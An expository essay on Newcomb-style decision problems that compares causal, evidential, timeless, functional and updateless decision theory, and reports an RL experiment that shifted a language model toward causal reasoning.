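A program that learns from experience may instead learn to two-box. Suppose it keeps a running average of what each act has earned and gradually shifts toward the better one. It currently takes one box in 90% of games. The predictor knows this rate but can't tell which act the program will try in a particular game, so it fills the closed box with a probability of 90%. With the same prizes, one-boxing then earns 0.9 × $10 = $9 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $1 = $10. Two-boxing earns $1 more whatever the rate,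 so the program does it more and more often. It ends up with about $1 a game, although always one-boxing would have earned it $10.

James Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. Aryal and colleagues explain that agents learning the values of acts in such settings can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, which are roughly what Schwarz calls stable. In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

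*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a training experiment from August 2026, found a similar effect in a language model. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Most used the payoffs in the example above, and some offered a larger reward for defecting alone. The model made 16 attempts at a time at each version. The researchers scored each attempt by how well its choice would do on average against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average. Training ran for 70 steps.

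Under this scoring, defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed group. If 90% of a large group cooperates, each cooperator averages 0.8 points and each defector 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, but it falls to 0 if everyone defects. Training therefore favors defection, even though universal defection leaves every copy worse off.

The change extended beyond the games. When asked 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, Kimi chose the causal one 3.4 times as often as before training. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. Seven of those 24 answers were to questions involving a predictor, although the training games had none. The researchers caution that they chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to find. They don't know how large it would be in commercial models, where other training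 might override it.

Kimi did not choose this change, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it could edit itself. If a causal program chose one rule in advance for itself and all its future copies, it would make them cooperate, because each would then get 1 point instead of 0. The training scored each attempt with the other copies' choices held fixed, so it pushed the model toward the rule that such a program would replace.

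## How timeless decision theory does without precommitment

The causal program that expected to play Newcomb's game had to edit its code before the predictor examined it. A timeless agent gets the same million dollars without preparing, even if she first hears of the game when the boxes are in front of her. She uses a different diagram from the causal program's to work out the consequences of each choice.

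### Seeing and doing

A *causal diagram* represents events as nodes, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Yudkowsky takes the method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and explains it with the example of a slippery sidewalk. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Seeing that the sidewalk is wet is evidence that it has rained, unless you poured the water on it yourself. To represent the pouring, Pearl deletes the arrows that lead into "wet", sets that node to its new value and recalculates only the nodes downstream. He calls this an *intervention* and writes it do(wet).

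An evidential agent treats her own act as an observation, while a causal agent treats it as an intervention. In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's earlier state of mind to the prediction and another to her act. The causal agent deletes the second arrow, so in her calculation, changing the act does not change the prediction.

Yudkowsky objects that a causal agent uses one diagram for other people and another for himself. Suppose Bob, a causal theorist, has watched a thousand games of Newcomb's problem. When the next player takes one box, Bob correctly infers that that box is full, but on his own turn he calculates as if his choice had no connection with what is in the box. Bob can answer that predicting an act and choosing one are different tasks, and that interventions are meant for choosing. To show that Bob has made a mistake, Yudkowsky needs to show that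 Bob's diagram leaves something out.

### A node for the computation

Suppose that two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think the two equally likely. You shouldn't pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number and the one on Neptune shows the second, because both will show the same number. If the screens were independent, that outcome would have a 25% chance and the ticket would be worth $25.

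An ordinary causal diagram can't represent the connection between two calculators that are both computing 678 × 987. Once you know the full physical state of both calculators, the diagram treats any remaining uncertainty about one screen as unrelated to the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, though he doesn't claim that numbers physically affect the calculators.

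Yudkowsky then treats decisions the same way. An agent weighing her options is running a computation whose output she doesn't yet know. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., put the copy through Newcomb's game, and fill the closed box if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. In the causal graph, one node represents the output of Andy's decision computation and has arrows to both the copy's choice and the original's. If Andy reasons causally, he imagines himself taking one box while the copy takes two. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 equals one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

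The predictor can be accurate without an exact simulation. It might simulate Andy in rooms with different wall colors, none matching the real room, and still be right 999 times in 1,000, because wall color has little effect on how people think about the boxes. For a good but fallible predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error, which he admits is somewhat ad hoc.

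### The rule and Newcomb's problem

Timeless decision theory moves the intervention from the act to the output of the computation. Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o. Each theory recommends the act a for which the following quantity, added up over all outcomes, is highest:

- Evidential: U(o) × P(o | act = a)
- Causal: U(o) × P(o | do(act = a))
- Timeless: U(o) × P(o | do(output of this computation = a))

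Yudkowsky's paper describes the timeless procedure only in words. He postpones the formal algorithm to justify some extra steps first, but never returns to it. A version of the third formula appears in his blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a timeless agent reasons as follows:

1. Set the output to "one box". She takes one box, and there is a 99% chance that the predictor filled it. This is worth $990,000.
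2. Set the output to "two boxes". She takes both, and there is a 1% chance that the closed box is full. This is worth $11,000.
3. Return the output with the higher value, which is "one box".

She gets the same result whether she does this calculation before or after the predictor fills the boxes. For each kind of agent, the table shows how much more taking one box is worth than taking both.

| Time of decision | Causal agent | Timeless agent |
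|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,000 more | $979,000 more |
| After the prediction | $1,000 less | $979,000 more |

By deciding on the spot, the timeless agent makes the choice that either agent would have bound herself to make.

### When the cause acts on desires

The timeless agent's figures for Newcomb's problem are the same as the evidential agent's, so we need the gum problem to tell the two apart. The gene in that problem influences people's choices, but only by affecting which computation they carry out. It can't change the output of a fixed computation, any more than it can change the product of two numbers.

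Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene follow the evidential rule and avoid gum, while carriers reason in some other way. His diagram has a node for each of these computations, and the gene determines which one controls a person's act. Louie is a carrier, but suppose he doesn't know this and thinks the chance is 50%. If the carriers' computation returns "chew", he puts his risk of a fatal abscess at 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%, since he will avoid gum if he isn't a carrier. If it returns "avoid", his risk is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%. His chance of having the gene is the same in both calculations, so he chews because that gives the lower risk.

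Yudkowsky and Soares represent desires explicitly in a similar problem, in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An agent's utility function values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, and she can't tell which function is hers. Suppose she has the lesion but assigns probability p to having it. The output she is considering controls her act only if she has the lesion, and it doesn't change p, so smoking is worth p × $1,000 more to her than abstaining.

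We can treat Newcomb's Soda in the same way, though Yudkowsky draws no diagram for it. The experimenter assigned the sodas at random, so the chance that the agent drank the chocolate soda is 50% whatever her computation returns. If the same computation controls her choice after either soda, vanilla ice cream is worth $1,000 more than chocolate. If each soda leads to a different computation, the one she is running controls her choice in only half of the cases, and the advantage falls to $500. She eats vanilla ice cream either way, which is also what she would have chosen before drinking the soda.

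These are weak tests of the theory, because they require someone who doesn't know her own desires or how she reasons. The correlation would also vanish in a population where everyone followed the same rule. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

### What the agent no longer needs

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes precommitment as an "expensive retreat to second-best". A timeless agent would pay nothing to bind herself before Newcomb's game, because she would take one box anyway. She also doesn't need to know about the game in advance, whereas a causal agent who learns of it after the predictor has studied her has missed her chance to commit.

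The timeless agent also does not have to overrule her own judgment. The resolute television viewer does, because she turns off the screen while she would still rather watch. When a timeless agent leaves the $1,000 behind, that choice ranks highest under her decision rule at that moment.

Some timeless agents would still need to bind themselves. Ulysses would still need the mast because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. Once he hears it, his computation starts from different preferences and returns "stay". Column, who wanted Row to trust her, could do without a commitment device only if Row's guess depended on how she was going to decide. If Row couldn't tell how she would decide, she would need a device that he could see.

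Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their rule also helps with willpower. In their example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, but skipping a trip is worth $1,000. They say that a causal agent never goes, because no single trip is necessary or sufficient for getting fit, whereas an agent who follows their rule goes because she sees that she will make the same decision every week. This overstates the contrast. A causal agent with a deadline and steady preferences would also get fit if she reasoned backward, because once she had no trips to spare, skipping one would cost her the million. Their argument is stronger when there is no deadline, but only if next week's decision depends on the same reasoning as this week's.

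A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found a case in which a timeless agent would prefer to use another rule. The agent must submit a program to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. The other programs in the pool follow timeless decision theory and know what the agent submitted, but they can't tell whether they are facing that program or one another. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

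If she submits a causal program, each of the others has an even chance of meeting it. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 to them. Defecting is worth only 1, because programs like them would then defect too. They therefore cooperate, and her causal program defects and collects 6, whereas a timeless program would have collected 5. Yudkowsky replies that the case falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the other programs respond to how hers would react to them, not just to what it decides.

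### Subjunctive dependence

Like timeless decision theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT) intervenes on a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that justifies this *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, you can be almost certain that the other does too, although neither affects the other.

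Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what one calculator shows, her note also depends on the sum, because she would have written something else if the result had been different. Correlation alone doesn't count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the scribe could have bought a green one without changing the other's color.

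An FDT agent imagines that her decision function has a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest of the world fixed. The predictor's forecast changes with the output, but the lesion does not. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does, she considers only two outcomes, mutual cooperation for $1,000,000 each and mutual defection for $1,000 each, so she cooperates. FDT also changes how an agent uses what she has observed, which matters if she can see into the boxes before choosing.

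Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea against the dominance argument for taking both boxes. That argument holds the prediction fixed while the choice varies. If we instead hold fixed the match between prediction and choice, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that each theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which theory is right. This weakens the case for two-boxing, but it also means their version of dominance doesn't independently support one-boxing.

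### Supposing that a computation had another output

The main technical objection is that the output of a fixed computation could not have been different. If an agent's function returns "one box" for a given input, that result is as necessary as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling 7,336. Yet she must suppose that it returns "two boxes" to evaluate that choice. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Ordinary logic doesn't help her evaluate such a conditional, because anything follows from a contradiction. "If the function returned 'two boxes', she would get a billion dollars" would be as true as "she would get $1,000".

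No accepted theory specifies how much else should change along with the output. An exact copy's choice clearly should change, but it is harder to say what should happen to the forecast of a predictor who uses a shorter program that usually agrees with the agent's, or who has only read that agents like her take one box. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges such gaps, including how to diagram computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly.

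Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the agent can't avoid the difficulty by asking instead what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor modeled the function she actually has, so she would still need to know what the predictor would have forecast if that function had behaved differently.

Yudkowsky replies that people can reason sensibly about an impossibility as long as they don't know it is one. Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could work out what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent who is still deciding doesn't know which of her outputs is impossible. By contrast, a causal agent facing an exact copy imagines one computation with two different outputs, which he can already see is contradictory. This is a good answer for an agent who is unsure what she will do, but it doesn't cover a simple program that can prove its output before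 it finishes comparing its options.

Yudkowsky also argues that a timeless agent can test her beliefs about what would happen if she chose differently. If she takes both boxes once out of curiosity, she will find the closed one empty, as she expected. A causal agent who is sure the closed box is empty expects to get nothing by taking it alone, yet if he tries this once, he will probably find a million dollars. The causal theorist replies that the predictor foresaw the experiment, and that in a proper test some outside force unknown to the predictor would make the agent take only the closed box, which he would then find empty. Neither test can decide between the theories, because each assumes one theory's way of working out what would happen if the agent chose differently.

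Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians already reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at working out what follows. An agent doesn't need a general theory of the impossible, only answers to narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would vary with her output. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a deterministic causal agent can perform only one act, so he too has to imagine acts he will never perform.

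A causal agent has a way to find out what depends on his acts, because Pearl worked out how to infer a causal diagram from observation and experiment. Nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their formula works only if someone supplies the right diagram, and that learning to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Yudkowsky's argument from time-invariance needed an account of how outcomes depend on decisions that was neither causal nor evidential. Timeless decision theory provides one for problems where we already know what depends on what. In the standard puzzles, we can draw the diagram of these dependencies because we are told that the predictor models the agent and the gene does not.

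The problem remained open in 2026. In recent experiments with a one-boxing program and with language models, researchers avoided it by telling each system how accurate the predictor was or how similar the other player was. An agent that trusts a false report of this kind could apply the timeless rule correctly and still cooperate with an opponent who only claims to reason the same way.

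## Plans undone by learning

A timeless agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because she imagines the prediction changing along with her choice. This is easier to imagine when the box is closed. If she could see the million dollars before choosing, she would know what the predictor had done, and taking the extra $1,000 would seem to cost her nothing. Seeing the money is what would undo her plan, so a better understanding of the predictor wouldn't save it.

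The walker who goes inland after hearing a storm warning has learned something, but she is still following her plan, which was to go inland if she heard one. The plans in this section also include an action for each possible observation, but once the agent has made the observation, she no longer wants to follow the plan.

### The transparent boxes

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, it left the large box empty.

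The phrase "on seeing both boxes full" prevents a contradiction. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a predictor that simply forecasts how many boxes the agent will take. She could follow the rule of taking only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. That rule would make any such forecast wrong, but it can't do the same to a forecast of what she would do on seeing both boxes full.

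An agent who sees both boxes full can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents both take the larger sum. The evidential agent took one box in the original problem because her choice was evidence of what the closed box held, but now she can see what it holds. Before the game, the two plans look very different. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

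- If she would take both boxes on seeing them full: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- If she would take only the large box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

(The last $1,000 is from the small box, which she can still take if she finds the large one empty.) Before the predictor studied her, either agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to the second plan.

The traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker would pay the same amount to bind herself to pay the driver. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the large box full, and handing over $1,000 corresponds to leaving $1,000 behind. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect they choose differently because one description draws attention to a death in the desert and the other to money left in a box. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little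 trust. If so, the intuition that the traveler should pay also gives their theory weaker support.

Gibbard and Harper had used a similar game to argue against one-boxing. In their story, a million people have played, and 10,000 of them found the million dollars. Only 100 of those 10,000 took the thousand they could also see. The others explained that if they were the sort of person who took it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd, and inferred that defending one-boxing on the ground that one-boxers get rich must also be mistaken.

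Yudkowsky agrees that the two cases must be treated the same way, but draws the opposite conclusion. Any agent able to rewrite her decision rule beforehand would choose one that passed up the thousand, so a reflectively consistent theory must recommend passing it up too. In his view, rejecting a new theory because its advice seems absurd means judging it by the theory one already holds, and nobody who did this could ever change theories.

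Functional decision theory reaches this answer by treating observations in an unusual way. A causal or evidential agent who sees a full box drops every possibility in which it is empty. An FDT agent instead uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing, which is what her decision function returns given the input "full". She then compares the possible outputs using the probabilities she had before she looked, which gives an expected $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Although she is looking at a full box, she imagines that if she took both, she would probably have seen an empty one.

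### Counterfactual mugging

The one-boxer in the transparent game leaves with a million dollars, but an agent who keeps to the best plan may get nothing for it in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so the predictor asks her for the $100.

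Before the coin is tossed, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. But once the coin has landed tails, she can no longer receive the $10,000, so paying only costs her $100.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse at this point. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, both would have committed to paying if asked early enough, but they differ about how early that is. The table shows what a commitment to pay is worth to each.

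| When the agent can commit | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies her | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After it studies her, before she learns how the coin landed | −$50 | $4,950 |
| After she learns that it landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

In the second row, the causal agent thinks the predictor has already settled whether she gets the $10,000 on heads, so committing only adds a 50% chance of losing $100. The evidential agent still counts her commitment as evidence of what the predictor expects. These figures assume neither agent suspects she may be a simulation inside the predictor. According to LessWrong, an agent who takes that possibility seriously may pay without any commitment, much as Neal's player takes one box.

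### What timeless decision theory covers

Yudkowsky is clear that an agent following the right theory leaves the $1,000 in the transparent game, but he works through his timeless procedure only for the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses. Under the procedure, she supposes that her computation returns "both boxes". In the transparent game she can also see that the large box is full, and the procedure doesn't specify whether she should hold that fixed. She takes one box if she lets the contents change with the prediction, and both if she doesn't.

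A timeless agent who has updated her beliefs in the ordinary way refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Letting more things change with her output doesn't help, because the coin would have landed tails whatever her computation returned. She would see a benefit in paying only if she gave weight to heads, which she knows did not happen. Yudkowsky posed the same puzzle with larger sums in a 2009 blog post about problems he couldn't solve. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but said he had no general theory that gave it.

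The 2010 paper's definition of dynamic inconsistency also excludes such cases. Yudkowsky calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if she would prefer different precommitments at different times "without having learned new information", and someone who sees a full box, or a coin showing tails, has learned something. She is still reflectively inconsistent, but counterfactual mugging also falls outside the decision-determined problems on which he compares rules, because an agent whose coin lands heads never has to decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the paper leaves some problems unsolved, and that solving them might require replacing its theory with a more general one.

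### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, had already published a more general theory there, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in August 2009, before the 2010 paper appeared. Dai explained, in a passage quoted on LessWrong, that he saw little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum's discussions with some of his own.

Under UDT, an agent finds the policy that looks best by the beliefs she held before observing anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for what she has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying on tails has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so she pays when she sees tails. She uses the coin's result to determine whether the policy requires her to pay, but not to revise her estimate of which policy is best.

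In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chose one act at a time, using her prior beliefs. He soon found a flaw in it. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing unless the two choices match. Let q be her probability that she would choose $10 after the other result. Choosing $10 is worth $10 × q and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − q), so she chooses $10 if q is above 2/3. In the revised version, she compares whole policies. She chooses $20 because "always choose $20" is worth $20, "always choose $10" is worth $10, and any policy that depends on the coin is worth nothing.

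In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) separate two ideas in UDT. One is choosing policies instead of acts, which they trace to Gauthier's work on assurances and threats. The other is treating the decision as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere, which they credit to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham developed the first idea without the second. Under his *cohesive decision theory* (2010), an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she could have chosen a complete plan at the outset. She needs no binding device and need not have thought about the problem beforehand. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, which differ in how she evaluates the plans. Under both, she should leave the $1,000 in the transparent game if the predictor has not yet studied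 her at the time from which she evaluates her plans.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail story to show why a causal agent that chooses policies can still do badly. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code and a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if studying the code makes him confident that the system will pay. The system can edit itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. It would do best to make itself refuse, since he could foresee the edit and would not release the virus. But by causal reasoning, nothing the system does now affects what he concludes from the old code. If it expects him to conclude that it will pay, it expects that refusing would lose it $150 million instead of $100 million. It could even be willing to pay almost $50 million to prevent someone from making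 the edit. An agent that also recognizes that the researcher is working out the output of the algorithm it is running would refuse.

Choosing by policy can require carrying out a threat that has failed, which Gauthier wanted to avoid. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Suppose the theft costs her $10 and punishing him costs her another $100. If Bob steals half the time from people who let it go, but only 2% of the time from people who punish, then a policy of letting it go costs her $5 on average, and a policy of punishing costs 0.02 × $110 = $2.20. Under UDT, she should therefore punish him, although by then it gains her nothing. Gauthier's test, applied to this one act, rules out punishing him, as it did for the farmer whose threat failed.

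### Two changes to the calculation

MacDermott and colleagues show more exactly what an agent must change to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act. They draw a causal diagram of each problem with separate nodes for the agent's act and for her *decision rule*, which determines how she acts given what she sees. An arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another links the rule to the prediction. In the transparent game, an arrow also runs from the prediction to the act, because she sees what the predictor has done.

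Write E[U | ...] for expected utility given whatever follows the bar. The theories then maximize different quantities:

- Evidential: E[U | act, observation]
- Causal: E[U | do(act), observation]
- Functional: E[U | do(decision rule)]

Unlike the causal formula, the functional one evaluates a rule instead of an act and doesn't condition on the observation. A causal agent needs both changes to leave the $1,000 behind. If she chooses a rule but still takes as given that the large box is full, the rule can affect only how many boxes she takes, so she picks a rule of taking both. If she sets aside what she has seen but still chooses an act, her choice doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes still comes out $1,000 ahead.

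Because the functional theory's diagram also includes logical connections, MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories: three that condition on observations and three "updateless" ones that do not.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both | Both | Defect |
| Functional, conditioning on observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
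| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The first three rows differ from the last three in their answer to the transparent-box problem, so an agent's answer there depends on whether she updates, not on how she thinks choices relate to predictions. A timeless agent who takes what she sees as given belongs in the third row. The updateless evidential theory gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues consider it an adequate substitute because it needs only correlations that an observer could record, and so avoids FDT's problem of discovering logical connections.

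### Paying not to look

An evidential agent can also protect herself in the transparent game by wearing a blindfold. If the predictor knows about the blindfold and forecasts what she will do with it on, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see the boxes, she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A causal agent has no use for one, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see them.

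Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the evidential rule. Economists generally hold that a rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. An FDT agent meets this standard in the transparent game, because she makes the same choice with or without the blindfold.

Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that what the agent will do with the evidence has no bearing on what the evidence is. Here the predictor empties the box because of how she would respond to seeing it full. An evidential theorist can therefore say that the predictor penalizes her for looking, and that it is sensible to avoid the penalty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that blindfolding oneself would be reasonable if it were the way to do best. They say the argument has force because an agent who follows their rule gets the money without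 a blindfold.

In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the evidential agent loses money because of a true message. An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't, he sends it a message that asks for $100 million and explains all this.

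Once it has the message, an evidential agent reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean there was one and a loss of $150 million. It pays. Before any message arrives, the two policies compare as follows:

- Pay if asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million lost
- Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million lost

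The evidential agent would therefore give up as much as $99.6 million in advance to make sure it never read its mail. Better self-knowledge wouldn't help, because an agent that is nearly certain it will pay still regards refusing as terrible news. Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, since paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

### Refusing a blackmailer

The causal agent is exposed to a different kind of blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program to publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

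When the letter arrives, causal and evidential agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she targets them. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse, while an FDT agent refuses without one. If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, a policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs nothing because she never sends the letter.

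If the blackmailer is fallible, refusing is risky. Let ε be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay and runs the program. Refusing then costs ε × $1,000,000 on average. Paying costs $1,000, assuming she always blackmails people who will pay. Refusing is better if ε is below 0.1%.

| Chance of blackmailing a refuser by mistake | Average cost of refusing | Cost of paying | Better policy |
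|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that an FDT agent refuses when the error rate is 0.09%. They then say that she pays when it is 0.011%, but at that rate refusing costs only $110, so she should refuse. They probably meant 0.11%.

The threshold is low because the demand is small compared with the damage. In general, refusing is better when ε is below the amount demanded divided by the damage threatened. In the virus story, where the demand is $100 million and the threatened damage is $150 million, a policy of refusing would be better even if the researcher wrongly released the virus on 60% of refusers.

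At an error rate of 0.09%, about one refuser in 1,100 gets the letter anyway. She knows the program is running and that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Paying would save her $999,000, but her policy is to refuse.

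## Should one act as one would have precommitted?

An FDT agent who gets the blackmailer's letter by mistake can defend her refusal to pay by saying that she would have accepted a binding commitment to refuse if someone had offered her one before the blackmailer made a prediction. The traveler who pays the driver and the player who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box can defend themselves in the same way. For an act A, the argument is:

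1. Beforehand, the agent would choose to bind herself to do A.
2. The outcome depends on whether she will do A, and not on whether anything binds her to do it.
3. If it is rational for her to bind herself to A, it is rational for her to do A when nothing binds her.
4. It is therefore rational for her to do A.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, and premise 2 helps make premise 3 plausible. If a predictor responds only to what the agent will do, a binding device gets her nothing she couldn't get by simply doing what it would bind her to do.

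### What the outcome depends on

In the transparent game, premise 2 is true by stipulation. In other cases it is hard to say whether an outcome depends on what the agent will do or is merely correlated with it. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a physical process that makes people likely to take one box and also puts the money in the closed box. An FDT agent would treat this process like the lesion in the smoking problem and take both boxes. Now suppose an observer examines the process and fills the closed box if the process is going to make the player take one box. The observer is a predictor, so the FDT agent should presumably take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding an observer between the same process and the money should change the answer. If we also imagine a series of observers who understand less and less of what they are doing,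 the right choice would have to change somewhere in the series.

In comments on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski replies that every decision theory has such flips. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse their order. But little is at stake in that case, because the acts are almost equally good. This defence works for FDT only if dependence comes in degrees. With the usual prizes, FDT's answer would then change at the point where one-boxing raised the chance of a full box by 0.1 percentage points, which is where the two options would be worth the same. If dependence is all or nothing, the calculated advantage of one-boxing could jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 at a single step in the series.

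MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and none wherever ours prints one. The two machines are doing the same sums if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different sums if they use it as we do. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm, and that the same is true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. Demski admits that this indeterminacy is a drawback, but thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering.

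This is a serious problem for FDT's definition of dependence, but it matters less to the argument from precommitment. That argument requires only that a predictor respond, in some sense, to what the agent will do, as the driver in the desert does.

### From binding oneself to acting unbound

Causal theorists mostly reject premise 3. In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess advises the agent to commit to one box while the predictor is still gathering information about her, and to take both boxes afterward. The economists who see Newcomb's problem as an ordinary problem of time consistency give the same advice. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares this with Kavka's toxin puzzle and concludes that someone can have a reason to intend an action without having a reason to do it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce also accepted, in a 2015 conversation,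 that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

A question from the writer Joe Carlsmith, which DiGiovanni quotes, makes this position look odd. Suppose the traveler in the desert could set up a bomb that would blow off her arm in the city unless she paid the driver. She would gladly do so, because the driver would then believe that she would pay. Carlsmith asks why she wouldn't then "skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay.

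A causal theorist can answer that the bomb changes what she is choosing between when she reaches the city:

| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| With the bomb | Loses $1,000 | Loses an arm |
| Without the bomb | Loses $1,000 | Loses nothing |

Paying is the better act only in the top row. So it can be rational to set up the bomb, and to pay once it is in place, and still not be rational to pay when there is no bomb. Premise 3 is a substantial claim that someone can deny without contradicting herself.

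Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing how well each kind of agent does. They call this the argument from utility and say it gives the argument from precommitment its force. As with the blindfold, they would recommend binding oneself if that were the way to do best, but an agent who follows FDT gets the ride without a bomb. They add that everyone should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. They would find it strange if a different theory were correct, because loving parents would then have to keep her from learning it.

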